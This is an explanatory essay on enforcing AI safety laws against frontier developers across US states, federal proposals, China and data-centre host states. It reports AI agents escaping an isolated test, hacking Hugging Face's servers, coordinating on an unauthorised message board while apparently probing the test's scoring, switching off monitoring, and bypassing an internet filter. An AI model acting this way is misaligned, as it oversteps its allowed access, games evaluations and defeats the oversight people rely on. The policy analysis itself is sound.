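# Who should enforce AI safety rules against a non-compliant developer

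## What does it mean to enforce an AI safety rule, and against whom?

AI safety rules are laws, orders and agreements meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies and public bodies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Enforcing such a rule means making a developer comply, punishing it for not complying, or making further violations impossible. A developer is non-compliant if it breaks a safety rule that binds it or refuses the inspection that would show whether it has.

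In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, a San Francisco company, after its models hacked another firm during a test. The prosecutor and the developer were both in California, but often they won't be in the same place. A developer can have its headquarters in one country, its data centres in a second and its customers in a third, while the damage occurs in a fourth. Any of those countries might respond, as might the European Union, a rival company or an international agency, and their powers differ greatly.

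### What the rules require

Binding law is recent, and there is still little of it. Much of it defines its targets by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

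California's SB 53 is a fair example of what the law now requires of AI developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes based on the results, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new release, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses in-house. It must report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of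 death or serious injury.

SB 53 lets the developer write much of the rule it must follow. The law sets no required level of security and no minimum test score, but it obliges the company to describe its approach and follow it. The penalty clause, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), covers failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with a ceiling of $1 million per violation. A company's promise therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework, and a company that promises little has few commitments to enforce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this design on the grounds that developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise and that regulators who fix detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a similar view of mandated transparency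 as a starting point. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

Voluntary pledges address some of the same issues but carry no penalties. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to "aim" for a board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No regulator can fine a company for missing those dates. In August the White House had also announced that it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating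 advanced models but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders can therefore hardly tell whether a company is complying with it.

A safety pledge can still have some legal force. A company that advertises its safety promises and breaks them may be deceiving its customers, which is unlawful in most places whether or not the promises themselves are binding. California's suit against OpenAI includes an argument of this kind.

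Treaties that would bind developers across borders remain proposals. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate training above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. They also propose their own treaty, under which national safety institutes could order a pause.

### Four kinds of non-compliance

The mildest breach is late or false paperwork. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check online whether a document is missing, but an investigator needs the company's internal records to tell whether one is false. SB 53 also excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and reasonable at the time, so a prosecutor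 has to show something about what the company knew.

A developer that refuses inspection may be hiding a violation or protecting trade secrets from an inspector it distrusts, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Refusal should therefore count as non-compliance in itself, because otherwise a developer could evade every other rule by refusing inspection. SB 53's penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from the developer's framework, but not refusal to admit an inspector. A prosecutor can still subpoena records.

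In a concealed incident, something has already gone wrong and the developer keeps it quiet. What counts as concealment depends on what the developer had to report, which SB 53 defines narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A California Assembly analysis records that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, the state's position was that the hack fell below the reporting threshold.

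The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models badly has less to report. A developer may also fail to discover problems through no choice of its own. California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

The gravest kind of breach is a prohibited training run or release, because it may be irreversible. A company can still file an overdue report or admit inspectors a month late, but if it publishes the weights of a dangerous model, strangers will copy them within hours, and no later order can retrieve the copies. SB 53 contains no outright ban. A developer may train a model of any size if it completes the required paperwork and follows its own framework, so a prohibition would have to come from a treaty cap, a government or court order, or a promise in the developer's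 framework not to release a model above some danger level.

### The stages of enforcement

Enforcement has five stages: detecting a breach, establishing that it occurred, ordering a remedy, penalising the developer, and incapacitating it. Incapacitation means taking away what the developer needs to break the rules, such as chips, electricity, cloud access or a market, whereas a penalty only gives it a reason to comply.

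The OpenAI case illustrates the earlier stages. The models escaped an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced this on 21 July 2026, so the public authorities relied heavily on the developer's disclosure to detect it. California then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* pointed out that this did not mean investigators had found any violation. The subpoena belongs to the stage of establishing whether one occurred.

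The lawsuit followed on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, which is a remedy, and to make it surrender any profits from the practices at issue, which works much like a penalty. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's claims are still allegations. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, which is closer to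 incapacitation.

Governments need not take the stages in order. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The directive did not require this, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic said it was necessary to ensure compliance. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, when the government lifted the restrictions, according to Park (2026) in *Claude Fable 5 Is Back After US Lifts Export Controls*. The directive was a national security measure, not a punishment for a proven breach of a safety rule, but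 it shows that a government can reach the last stage quickly and with little explanation if it skips the earlier ones.

Different actors usually handle different stages of enforcement. An employee, an auditor, a watchdog group or the victim may detect a breach. A court establishes that the breach occurred and orders the remedy. An export-control office unfamiliar with the safety framework may have the power to cut off chips, while the government of the country where the data centre is located may have the power to cut off its electricity. Enforcement can fail at any handover between these actors. A victim with good evidence may have no court to take it to, and a court may issue a sound order that nobody with the power to carry it out will act on.

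### Rules that cross borders and powers that do not

International lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three parts. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, names them prescription (making rules), adjudication (applying them, chiefly in court) and enforcement (carrying them out). All three can concern people and events abroad, but some are harder to extend abroad than others.

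The classic authority on where a state may enforce its laws is *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* (1927), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey put the French officer of the watch on trial. France objected, and the court sided with Turkey. The judgment holds that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless custom or a treaty permits it, but it allows a state considerable freedom to judge, on its own soil, what people did elsewhere. Turkey could try the officer because he was in Turkey, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

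The law is less settled on how far a country may extend its rules to conduct abroad. The chapter *Jurisdiction* in Oxford's public international law collection notes that international courts have given little guidance and that national courts have developed much of the law. But the limit on enforcing rules abroad is fairly firm. It covers not only arrests but also gathering evidence in another country without its consent, and even delivering a summons there can lead that country to protest.

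An AI safety law can cover a developer that the government enforcing it cannot reach directly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever it has its headquarters, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A foreign developer with users in Manhattan may therefore owe New York an incident report, even though the state's inspectors cannot enter its overseas data centre. New York can, however, act on whatever the developer has within reach, such as a local office, a bank account or paying customers. Washington used its reach in this way with the June directive, when it gave an order to an American company and users all over the world lost access.

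### Five states and one developer

A hypothetical case helps to keep these powers apart. Suppose a developer incorporated in state A trains its models in state B, sells them in state C and harms people in state D, while state E borders B. ("State" here means a country; California, in this scheme, is a part of A.) Each has a different hold on the developer:

- A is the home state, where the developer is incorporated or has its headquarters: it can question the directors, fine the company and order it to stop.
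- B is the host state, with the data centres or staff on its territory: it can send in inspectors, seize the chips and cut the power.
- C is a market state, where people buy or use the models: it can ban sales and take fines out of local revenue.
- D is an affected state, one that suffers harm or is credibly exposed to it: it can document the damage, open its courts to victims and press A and B to act.
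- E can control what crosses its border with B and put diplomatic or economic pressure on it, and it too is an affected state if the danger credibly reaches it.

Sharing a border with B gives E no legal power inside B. Proximity is also a poor guide to who is in danger, since a cyberattack launched from B may do damage on another continent without affecting E.

Suppose the developer conceals an incident in which its model shut down hospitals in D. D knows the hospitals shut down but has no logs to show why. The logs are on machines in B, the people who decided to conceal the incident work in A, and C may learn about it from a newspaper. Detecting the breach, proving it, punishing it and preventing the next one is more than any of the five can do without help, unless it fills several of these roles at once. The United States often does, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there and sell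 their products there.

The list also assumes that A treats the developer as an ordinary company. If the developer is acting alone, B, C, D and E can ask A for documents, witnesses and help in collecting a fine, and A has its own reasons to agree. If A protects the developer, it ignores those requests, and the other four can act only on their own territory. If A directs the developer, because the project belongs to its army or intelligence service, A's treasury in effect pays any fine, and seizing the chips in B is an act against a foreign government.

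It isn't always obvious which of these situations applies. The Trump administration prefers to let AI companies police themselves, but several states, including California and Florida, are pursuing OpenAI anyway. Declining to regulate an industry falls short of shielding a particular offender, though a victim in D might see little difference. Even laws that bind private developers can exempt some government activity. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".

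## Can the developer's home state be relied on to enforce?

A developer's home state has more direct power over the company than any other government. Its police can search the offices, and its courts can order the directors to hand over emails and jail them for contempt if they refuse. If the company won't pay a fine, a court can take the money from its bank account. All this happens on the home state's own territory, so the *Lotus* judgment's limit on enforcement abroad doesn't apply. Another country that wants the same emails usually has to ask for them.

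Most of the witnesses also live in the developer's home state, and its law determines whether they can speak without losing their jobs. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Under the text in AGORA, an employee who sues has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless. The law protects only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, but a foreign parliament could hardly offer an engineer in San Francisco similar protection.

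A government may have these powers and prefer not to use them. Frontier developers pay taxes, employ voters and attract investment. A government that shuts one down loses those benefits, while many of the people it protects live abroad. Its armed forces may also be one of the developer's customers. If the government believes it is racing another country, it will also fear that pausing its own company will help the rival. These motives are likely to be strongest in the worst cases, because a model dangerous enough to justify a shutdown may also be the one with the most economic and military value to the government.

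The United States is the obvious place to test both arguments because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. It is a federal country, so "the home state" means a national government and fifty US states, which each have some power over the same developer and have behaved quite differently.

### What California, New York and Illinois can order

Three US states have passed safety laws for frontier developers that share much of their wording. New York's RAISE Act took its final form in the State Senate's *S. 8828*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

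| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
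| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalty for operating unregistered | No registration | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Power to halt training or withdraw a model | None | None | None |

All three laws apply their main penalties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that can incur it. To collect a penalty, the attorney general has to sue and prove a breach in court. The laws penalise the same breaches, except that Illinois also penalises failure to have an audit done.

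New York comes closest to requiring a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts but no safety information, and the act gives the office no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. If a company never files, the office can charge it $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. A year without a filing would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, less than the maximum penalty for a single false statement. The office's power to write rules may be more useful, since it can consider requiring further reports, including information about what happened after an incident.

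Illinois has done more to detect violations. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's pay can't depend on the findings, and the auditor may see all the materials reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The audit report must describe any material departure from the act's framework and disclosure rules, including departures from the company's own framework, and give the reasons. The Illinois attorney general could then start from a professional's written account of a breach, which California's doesn't get. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can also redact the attorney general's copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a developer that wanted to hide something would probably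 use those redactions first.

The lack of a power to stop a model is partly offset because all three acts leave existing law in place. California's attorney general can still ask a judge to order changes under older statutes, as he did in November. But SB 53 mentions injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, so a judge asked to restrain a training run would get no guidance from it on when that is justified, and would have to rely on general rules about nuisances and unfair business practices.

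Both states cut their maximum penalties. SB 53's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. New York's fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments also removed New York's special protections for whistleblowers. Industry had fought the New York bill hard. One campaign group alone had put at least $300,000 behind fighting AI regulation in the state in 2025, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported, and the bill's sponsor complained of "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. New York's cut fits the prediction that a government will go easy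 on a valuable industry, though lobbying may not explain all of it, since the amendments also brought the law closer to California's, which companies already had to follow.

Illinois fits it less well. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the state's House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate. The large developers may now accept outside checks, or they may support laws whose penalties they can easily afford. Either way, the legislature faced little resistance when it added the audits.

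There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 so far. New York and Illinois can't have imposed penalties under their own laws, which take effect in January 2027. New York is preparing to enforce its law. It has opened an online portal for developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Staffing will matter as much as the size of the fines. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The pool of experts is small, as the contributors' careers show. Since working on the report, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.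 A state that wants to check a developer's safety claims has to recruit from the same pool as the developer, which can usually pay more.

New York legislators have already proposed a tougher law, the RAISE Act 2.0. It would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. It would require yearly outside audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out themselves, and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings. It would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. This would close a gap, because a laboratory that trains enormous models but sells nothing yet can fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, however dangerous its work. Daily fines would also help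 because they keep growing until the company complies, whereas it could pay a single large fine and carry on as before.

### Washington prefers promises

The federal government has far more power over a developer than California does. It controls exports, classified information and military contracts, and its orders apply nationwide. But its main arrangement for AI safety, the White House Accord of September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but without a statute an overseer can do little more than complain when a company breaks its word.

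Congress has many proposals for stronger enforcement. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on the trade site Auton AI News. The penalty figure comes from that article, not from the bill's text. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

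In July, Warner had made a related proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and the testing of frontier models before their public release (U.S. Senate, 2026). His bill defines a frontier model by its ability, with or without modification, to perform tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The three state laws define it by the number of operations used to train it. Warner's definition would cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model.

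Other proposals would have private inspectors do much of the compliance checking. A bipartisan draft that Roll Call (2026) described in June would require large developers to hire a licensed "Independent Verification Organization", which would check compliance twice a year and send the results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. Breaking the safety requirements, failing to comply with the audit rules or misleading the government could cost up to $1 million a day. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a text dated 22 July, also provides for licensed verifiers to assess the frameworks of very large developers.

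The most forceful bill is an older one, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. According to the text at Congress.wiki, it would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with its requirements. It is the only one of these bills that clearly makes compliance a condition of putting a model on the market. It also sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, while the other bills set maximums. A single violation that continued for 30 days would therefore cost at least $30 million under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and at most $7.5 million under the reported terms of Schatz–Warner.

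The administration has tried to restrain the US states that do regulate AI. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or free speech. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order lacks the force of an act of Congress, so it can't cancel SB 53 or RAISE by itself. But states that don't comply risk losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. New York's governor still signed RAISE that month.

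An act of Congress could go much further. According to Mills, a House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years but let states keep regulating how people deploy and use AI. Much of SB 53 covers what a company does before release, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, guarding the weights and assessing the risks of models it uses in-house, and those provisions look the most likely to be overridden. Supporters of a single federal rule fairly argue that a developer shouldn't have to satisfy fifty sets of inspectors and that a national regulator would have access to intelligence that California doesn't. Their argument is much weaker if Congress overrides the state laws before it has created that regulator.

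SB 53 already makes an exception where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer. This exception bears on the military motive. If a defence contract forbade a company to reveal how it was using a model, California's reporting duties would not apply to that information, and state officials might never learn what was withheld.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC can demand documents and sue companies that mislead their customers, so it is more useful against a developer that advertises precautions it doesn't take than against one that is openly reckless.

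### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested much of this. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without identifying who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and it said so publicly the next day.

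OpenAI made that announcement before any authority had ordered it to, though it was under some pressure, because the victim had already gone public and had every reason to look for the attacker. OpenAI also contained the agents, and in August it said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 26 August it published its technical report, and two outside groups published theirs the same day. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. By the end of August, the public knew a good deal about the attack, mostly from OpenAI and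 METR, which has no power to compel anyone.

California issued a subpoena and filed a lawsuit, and Florida requested an injunction. Senator Hawley also opened an inquiry in September, Axios reported. Congress can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine a company or order it to change its tests. The FTC's investigation covers the whole industry and, according to Axios, began before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the admission can't have prompted it.

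SB 53 itself played little visible part in this, because California held that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. That reading is open to some doubt. The law's definition of a reportable incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, with an exception only for tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would hide messages from their supervisors. But a prosecutor making this argument would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, for which SB 53 sets a high bar. These difficulties probably explain why California's attorney general chose older laws.

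Those laws take a long time to enforce. Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's admission and California's lawsuit, and a judgment could take far longer. In another incident on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). California had not yet sued, so any protection the public had that month came from OpenAI's own decision to stop the run and then pause other work with its most capable models.

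The federal government can act much faster when it chooses to, as its June directive on two Anthropic models showed. It issued no comparable order against OpenAI after the July attack, although by then there was a victim, a confession and a detailed account of what had gone wrong. The June directive concerned who could use a model, whereas the July attack concerned how a company ran its tests, which export controls are poorly suited to address. Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame the inaction on a general lack of federal power. The administration used an existing power for what it regarded as a matter of national security, but it has left the hazards of a laboratory's internal work mainly to the laboratory.

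This was also an easy case in some ways. Hugging Face is based in New York, so the developer, the victim and the courts were all in one country, and American politicians had to answer to American voters. If the servers had belonged to a hospital in Brazil, the evidence and the defendant would still have been in California, but fewer officials would probably have competed to take the case. The response after July suggests that the United States can be relied on to investigate a developer that has admitted to harming another American company. It offers less reassurance about a breach that the developer conceals, and very little that the United States would stop a dangerous project before it does damage.

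### China can suspend a service

Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend its service, a power that the American state laws leave out. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) let the responsible authorities warn a provider and order it to correct a violation, and Article 21 lets them order a suspension if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies and leads their enforcement. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, which gives officials some knowledge of a product before anything goes wrong.

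Chinese companies take these rules seriously. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off custom humanlike agents before new rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026 (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). But no Chinese authority is publicly known to have suspended a leading model because of the kind of catastrophic risk that SB 53 describes. Many of the 2023 measures' requirements concern illegal content, personal data and harm to users.

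The measures also would not cover a case like the Hugging Face attack. Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the power to suspend would not apply to a laboratory whose agents escaped during an internal test. Police could still treat the break-in as a crime under China's general laws on hacking. Beijing has shown that it can make companies withdraw a consumer product, but no public case has yet tested whether it would halt an internal project that the government valued.

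## What can a state that hosts the data centres do?

A data centre for frontier AI occupies a known site, can draw as much electricity as a city, and holds equipment worth billions of dollars. The host state can exercise authority over all three through ordinary planning, energy and criminal laws, even if it has no AI law.

### Land, power and the right of entry

The host's bargaining power is greatest before construction starts, while the developer still needs land, planning permission and a grid connection. The government can attach conditions to each, such as entry for inspectors, advance notice of large training runs, or a right to suspend work after an incident. Adding conditions later is harder because some investment contracts freeze the law that applies to a project, and many investment treaties let a foreign company claim compensation if the host seizes its property or treats it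 unfairly. A host that may want to stop a training run should write that power into the original contract.

A host state can also give up its access to a data centre by contract. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). A developer worried about theft of its model weights could ask for similar terms, and a host competing for the project might accept them.

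A state can cut off a data centre's electricity without any understanding of software. This may not work at once, since many sites have backup generators and some produce their own power. It also disrupts other services if the same building runs hospital records or bank payments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes data centres that do only AI work, so that governments can monitor the power draw and take enforcement measures without affecting other users. It also advises against putting them on military bases, where the risk of leaking secrets would make inspections much harder.

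Inspectors can count a data centre's chips on their first visit, but they also need the logs, the code and someone who can interpret them to identify a prohibited training run. Officers can seize servers without knowing what ran on them. But the seized chips still work, so a government that keeps them could become an AI developer itself.

### If the host ordered a training run to stop

Suppose a host discovers that a developer is training a model above a legal limit and orders it to stop. Staff can halt the run within minutes. The developer loses little work, because training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the model from which training can resume. For a model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers), a checkpoint takes up about 16 terabytes, assuming 16 bytes per parameter to cover the extra figures that training needs. A connection carrying 100 gigabits per second could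 send it abroad in about 21 minutes:

16 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,280 seconds

A careful developer would already have a copy elsewhere.

The length of the delay then depends on how many other chips the developer has. If the run had 30 days left on 100,000 chips, a developer that could free 50,000 equally fast chips in another country would need about 60 days to finish, plus the time to set them up. A developer with no spare chips might have to build a data centre. The first two buildings of one Abu Dhabi site should take about a year and a half from land clearance to operation, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres. The same order could therefore delay a large developer by a month and a small one by more than a year.

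If a host state suddenly seized a data centre, the effects would probably be similar to those of wartime damage. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, strikes damaged two of Amazon Web Services' data-centre zones in the United Arab Emirates. Jesse Marks, who runs a research consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can fairly easily shift services from a damaged site to another, usually abroad. Yet Amazon said in September that it couldn't restore data that existed only in one of its Emirati zones. A developer whose data centre was seized would lose the chips, but it would lose the model only if it had kept no copy elsewhere. A host that wanted to stop the developer from moving the model elsewhere would have to cut the network connection before it served the seizure order.

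### Who controls Stargate UAE?

The Abu Dhabi site is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI will use. G42, an Emirati AI company, is paying for the buildings, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips too. Epoch projects that the site will have 200 megawatts of computing by December 2026, equivalent to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and 1,000 megawatts by about January 2028, or about two million H100s. Both dates are uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when the first two buildings were only partly complete.

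The US government has long attached conditions to chips for the UAE. A 2024 licence for a Microsoft-run facility restricted access by people from countries under US arms embargoes, and particularly by people and organisations in China, according to Verdict's *US approves advanced AI chips export to Microsoft facility in UAE*. Microsoft says it had to meet strong cybersecurity and national security conditions to get its licences, which allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country. G42 and Microsoft also have an assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It sets binding standards for security, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI", according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

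The US approved the sale of advanced chips to G42 itself in November 2025. A compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment governs their use, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), the chief executive of Core42, G42's cloud company, said the system combines physical safeguards against chip diversion with controls on access to the systems.

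In July 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a looser licensing rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lets Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, receive advanced chips without a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise, and if they haven't "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule doesn't define that phrase. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition, and that it could mean anything from incorporating in a US state to selling a majority stake. In Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, people familiar with the talks said Emirati officials had indicated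 that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned.

The UAE could shut down the Stargate site. It controls the land and the grid, and a member of its ruling family controls the company paying for the buildings. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the planned campus, which includes Stargate, could at full capacity use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. No developer could connect a load that size without the state's help.

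Inspection would be harder, because OpenAI and Oracle will operate the machines. Emirati officials could enter the buildings, but they would need the companies' cooperation to see what a training run was doing. The American conditions are meant mainly to keep the technology away from China, not to help the host examine a model. American law would still apply to the chips after a seizure, because the July rule covers transfers within the UAE as well as exports to it. Government agencies are approved recipients, so on a plain reading an agency could hold the chips, but it would need a US licence to pass them to a state-owned company outside the approved list.

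### Why a host might hold back

The UAE depends on the United States for the rest of the project. Epoch AI projects that seven-eighths of Stargate's computing power will arrive after the first phase opens, and Washington could stop the supply by changing its rule. The UAE has worked hard for its status, which no other Middle Eastern state has, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than two and a half times its annual output on the figures in Fortune (2025). It would hardly risk all this to discipline an American company that Washington wanted to leave alone. If Washington wanted the company stopped, the same dependence would make the UAE a willing partner. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested using such leverage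 for safety by threatening, as a last resort, to withhold chips from countries that ignored a scheme for checking cloud customers.

The host may also have invested in the developer. If so, it would have a financial interest in a company it regulates, which is also its tenant and supplier. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies in late 2026, while regional funds were reportedly in talks to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

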